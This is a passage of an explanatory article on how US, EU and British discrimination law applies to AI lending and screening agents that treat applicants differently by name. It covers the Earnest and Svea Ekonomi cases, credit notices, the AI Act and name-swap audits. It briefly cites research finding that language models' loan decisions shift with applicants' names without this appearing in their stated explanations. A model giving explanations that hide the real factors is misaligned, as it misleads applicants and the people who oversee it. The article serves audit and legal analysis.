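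State law may still offer a remedy. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state.

The rule also makes it harder to challenge how lenders treat people before they apply. According to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate. A chatbot that gave Samir shorter and less helpful answers than it gave Emily Larson, without mentioning his origin, would probably not violate the ban.

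### The duty to give reasons

A lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The 2026 rule left this duty unchanged.

Samir might never receive such a notice, because the lender only delayed his application. If the lender needs more documents, it can send a notice of incompleteness that lists what is missing and sets a deadline. In that notice, the lender would ask for proof of the brother's transfer without explaining why the model had flagged the transfer.

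If Samir missed the deadline and the lender refused the loan, the stated reason might be "unable to verify source of funds", which would be true but incomplete. Under the commentary, a lender has to name the factors that counted against an applicant but doesn't have to explain how or why. Samir would learn from the notice which papers to find, but not that the lender hadn't asked applicants with English names for any.

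The reasons in the notice must be the ones the lender actually used. Arcuschin and colleagues found that names and other details can change a language model's loan decisions without appearing in its explanations. A lender that copies such an explanation into its notices may therefore unknowingly give a false reason.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its underwriting, the process of deciding who gets a loan and at what price. The case shows what a regulator looks for in automated lending and what it can make a lender change, although it did not concern names or language models.

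The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out the allegations in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document. Earnest denied them and admitted no violation, and no court ruled on them.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because former students of their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A name-swap test would not have found the problem, because it changes the applicant's name but not the college.

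Until 2018, underwriters could also override the model. Some gave better terms to applicants with jobs at top law firms, and Earnest had no written policy on how to make such exceptions and no practice for recording them. It allegedly designed a later model at least partly to reproduce earlier decisions, so arbitrary human choices could become part of an automated system. Earnest also allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact.

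The allegation closest to Samir's case was that, until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected anyone who had neither US citizenship nor a green card, before looking at their ability to repay. The Attorney General argued that this risked discrimination by national origin. Earnest's rule used applicants' stated immigration status, whereas the agent in Samir's case guessed from a name that someone was foreign.

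The notices were allegedly faulty too. Employees picked the reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu that left out some of the factors the model used. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. When a program that generated reasons failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out the reason without being able to see how the model had produced its result.

Under the settlement, Earnest must:

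- test its models and automatic rejection rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update;
- keep an inventory of its models, their training data and their test results;
- keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years;
- stop using college default rates and school rankings, and stop automatically rejecting applicants without a green card;
- use interpretable models and check that every notice gives accurate reasons.

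It must also report to the Attorney General for several years. The requirement for interpretable models would be hard to meet with a language model.

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents the case as a warning to other lenders. Part of the case relied on the effects test for disparate impact, which the CFPB has since removed. But the Attorney General also relied on the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the CFPB can't change, and the claims about notices don't depend on the effects test.

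### Housing, contracts and services in the United States

Because Samir wants a mortgage, he can also use the Fair Housing Act. It covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and its protected traits include race, colour, religion and national origin. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that a claim under the Act can rest on disparate impact. Samir can therefore bring a disparate-impact claim over his mortgage even if ECOA no longer allows one, but he could not use the Act for a car loan.

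On January 14, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published a proposal in the Federal Register (2026) to withdraw its rules on disparate impact claims. Those rules set out what each side has to prove, according to the National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. Lehman (2026) writes in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that if the proposal becomes final, courts will have to decide these cases without HUD's framework. The proposal would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

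A company that screens tenants for landlords may also face discrimination claims. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, renters who used housing vouchers argued that the company's scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A federal court in Massachusetts let part of the case proceed, and SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting fault.

Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens. It applies to loans, leases, jobs and many other private agreements. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed an Arab-American professor to sue under it, because the law covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. It doesn't cover discrimination based on religion or place of birth alone, and plaintiffs must prove that the discrimination was intentional.

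An audit for a Section 1981 case should therefore hold birthplace constant. If every application listed Ohio as the birthplace and the agent still delayed applicants with Arabic names, ancestry would be a more likely explanation than foreign birth. Some courts also require the loss of an actual contract right and may not accept a delay. Samir's best evidence of such a loss would be the expired interest rate.

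Section 1981 can apply to some grants. In the *Fearless Fund* case (2024), a federal appeals court held that a grant competition open only to businesses owned by Black women probably violated the law, because the entrants made a contract with the fund. A charity that gives people money for rent with no conditions might not be making a contract.

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion or national origin in hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places. It doesn't cover most banks or online services. If a hotel's booking agent asked Samir for extra identification because of his name, he could seek a court order to stop the practice, but not damages. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a discriminatory effect without intent violates Title II. Many state laws cover more kinds of business.

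Title VI of the same Act applies to organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals and many housing and welfare programmes. It covers race, colour and national origin but not religion, though a Jewish or Sikh applicant may still be protected if the discrimination is based on shared ancestry. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs have had to prove intent, so only agencies could enforce rules against disparate impact. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. A hospital patient who waited longer because a triage agent misread a name would therefore need evidence of intentional discrimination.

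### Svea Ekonomi and discrimination without hostility

In 2015 a man in Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him, although he had no record of missed payments. It had not looked at his income and relied on a statistical score that used his sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

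Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in March 2018 that this was direct discrimination. It ordered Svea Ekonomi to stop using the method, with a fine of €100,000 if it disobeyed. The company had judged one person by how other people with the same traits had repaid their debts, without any hostility towards men or Finnish speakers.

The reasoning fits Samir's case closely. A lender might show that people with Arabic names do receive more money from abroad than others. That wouldn't justify treating him differently because of his ethnic origin, since the average says nothing about where his brother lives. (The US Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in *Manhart* in 1978, when an employer charged women more for pensions because women live longer on average.)

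It was easier for the Finnish applicant to prove discrimination than it would be for Samir. A scorecard assigns points to each trait, so anyone who has the scorecard can recalculate the result for a woman or a Swedish speaker. A language model has no such list of points, but swapping the name and comparing the results is one way to estimate how the result would change.

### European and British equality law

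The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment, education, healthcare, social protection, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. Direct discrimination requires no hostile motive, and outside employment it can almost never be justified. Indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, is lawful if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

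But the directive doesn't cover different treatment based on nationality, which matters when an agent treats a name as "foreign". In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish car-loan company asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and its close partners. The EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination based on ethnic origin, because a person's country of birth doesn't by itself determine their ethnicity.

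A lender in Samir's case would rely on that judgment. Samir could answer that a name indicates ethnicity more directly than a birthplace does, especially if the agent delays citizens with Arabic names who were born in the country but not people with local names who were born abroad. An auditor could check for this pattern by varying names and birthplaces separately. The brother's name should not be an obstacle, because in *CHEZ* (2015) the same court let a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma complain about a measure aimed at her mostly Roma district.

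Religion has less protection, because a separate EU directive covers it in employment but not generally in housing or services. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending protection to those areas, but the proposal stalled because it needs the agreement of every member state. Some countries, including Finland, extend protection beyond employment in their own laws. A new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, also prohibits discrimination on grounds including religion in the conditions for getting a loan, but it doesn't cover mortgages.

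EU law also makes discrimination easier to prove. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. Suppose a consumer group submits 1,000 matched pairs to a Finnish lender's agent. The agent asks for extra papers only under the Arabic-coded name in 60 pairs, and only under the Finnish-coded name in 10. The gap is 5 percentage points in favour of Finnish-coded names, and McNemar's test gives 49² / 70, or about 34, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. If a court accepted this as enough to presume discrimination, the lender would have to prove that the name played no part in Samir's delay. In the United States, the burden of persuasion would stay with Samir.

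Getting access to the agent may be harder than running the test. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a Russian-born engineer and told her nothing when she asked who had got the job. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination.

Data-protection law gives applicants another way to find out how an automated decision was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. It suggested that it might be adequate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For names, that would amount to testing the applicant's own file with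 a different name.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers race and religion in employment, housing, services and public functions. It defines race to include nationality as well as colour and ethnic or national origins, so a lender couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its agent reacted to nationality. Service providers can't justify direct discrimination by race or religion, and the burden of proof shifts much as it does in the EU.

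Good motives are no defence there either. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pensionable age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated by sex, because the man would have got in free if he had been a woman.

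### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to reduce the risk of discrimination before it happens, whereas equality law usually applies afterwards. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes most of those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for essential public benefits, as well as systems that triage emergency patients.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, examine the training and test data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as an employer or lender, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use. Public bodies and lenders that score creditworthiness must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the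 system. People significantly affected by a high-risk system will be able to ask the deployer for an explanation. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

The Act doesn't prescribe a name-swap test or set a maximum gap between groups. It is unclear whether the Act would cover the agent that flagged the transfer to Samir. Its credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and a lender might describe a search for foreign money as fraud detection. Another exception covers narrow or preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents for the person who makes the decision. That exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which an agent that infers origin from names arguably does.

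These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses described here (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Existing equality and data-protection laws apply in the meantime.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what such duties are meant to prevent. The tax authority chose which applicants to check using a risk model that took account of whether they had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations. Officials could find and remove nationality from that model because it was an explicit field, but an agent that infers foreignness from a name has no such field, so someone has to test whether names affect its decisions.

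### The rules by setting

The table lists only protected traits that a name is likely to suggest.

| Setting | Protected traits | Who may be liable | Is intent required? | What a name-swap audit could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring (Title VII) | Race, colour, religion, national origin | Employer, possibly the vendor | For disparate treatment, but not impact | Evidence that the tool treats name-coded groups differently |
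| US credit (ECOA) | Race, colour, religion, national origin | Lender | Impact alone is no longer enough under the 2026 rule; conscious intent may not be needed for treatment | Gaps in approvals, interest rates and requests for documents |
| US housing and mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | Race, colour, religion, national origin | Landlord or lender, possibly the screening company | No | Evidence of treatment; proof of impact needs data on real applicants |
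| US contracts (Section 1981) | Race, including ancestry and ethnicity | The other party to the contract | Yes | Gaps between names when the stated birthplace is the same |
| US hotels and restaurants (Title II) | Race, colour, religion, national origin | The business | Unsettled | Different replies to the same booking request |
| US federally funded programmes (Title VI) | Race, colour, national origin | The organisation that receives the money | Yes, in private lawsuits | Gaps in priority or waiting time |
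| EU hiring | Racial or ethnic origin, religion | Employer | No | Facts that may shift the burden of proof |
| EU credit, housing and services | Racial or ethnic origin; religion in consumer credit and under some national laws | Lender, landlord or service provider | No | Facts that may shift the burden of proof |
| British hiring, housing and services (Equality Act) | Race, including nationality; religion | Employer, landlord or service provider | No | Facts that may shift the burden of proof |
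| EU high-risk systems (AI Act, from December 2027) | No separate list; refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits | Provider and deployer | No | Test results for the provider's bias checks and the deployer's monitoring |
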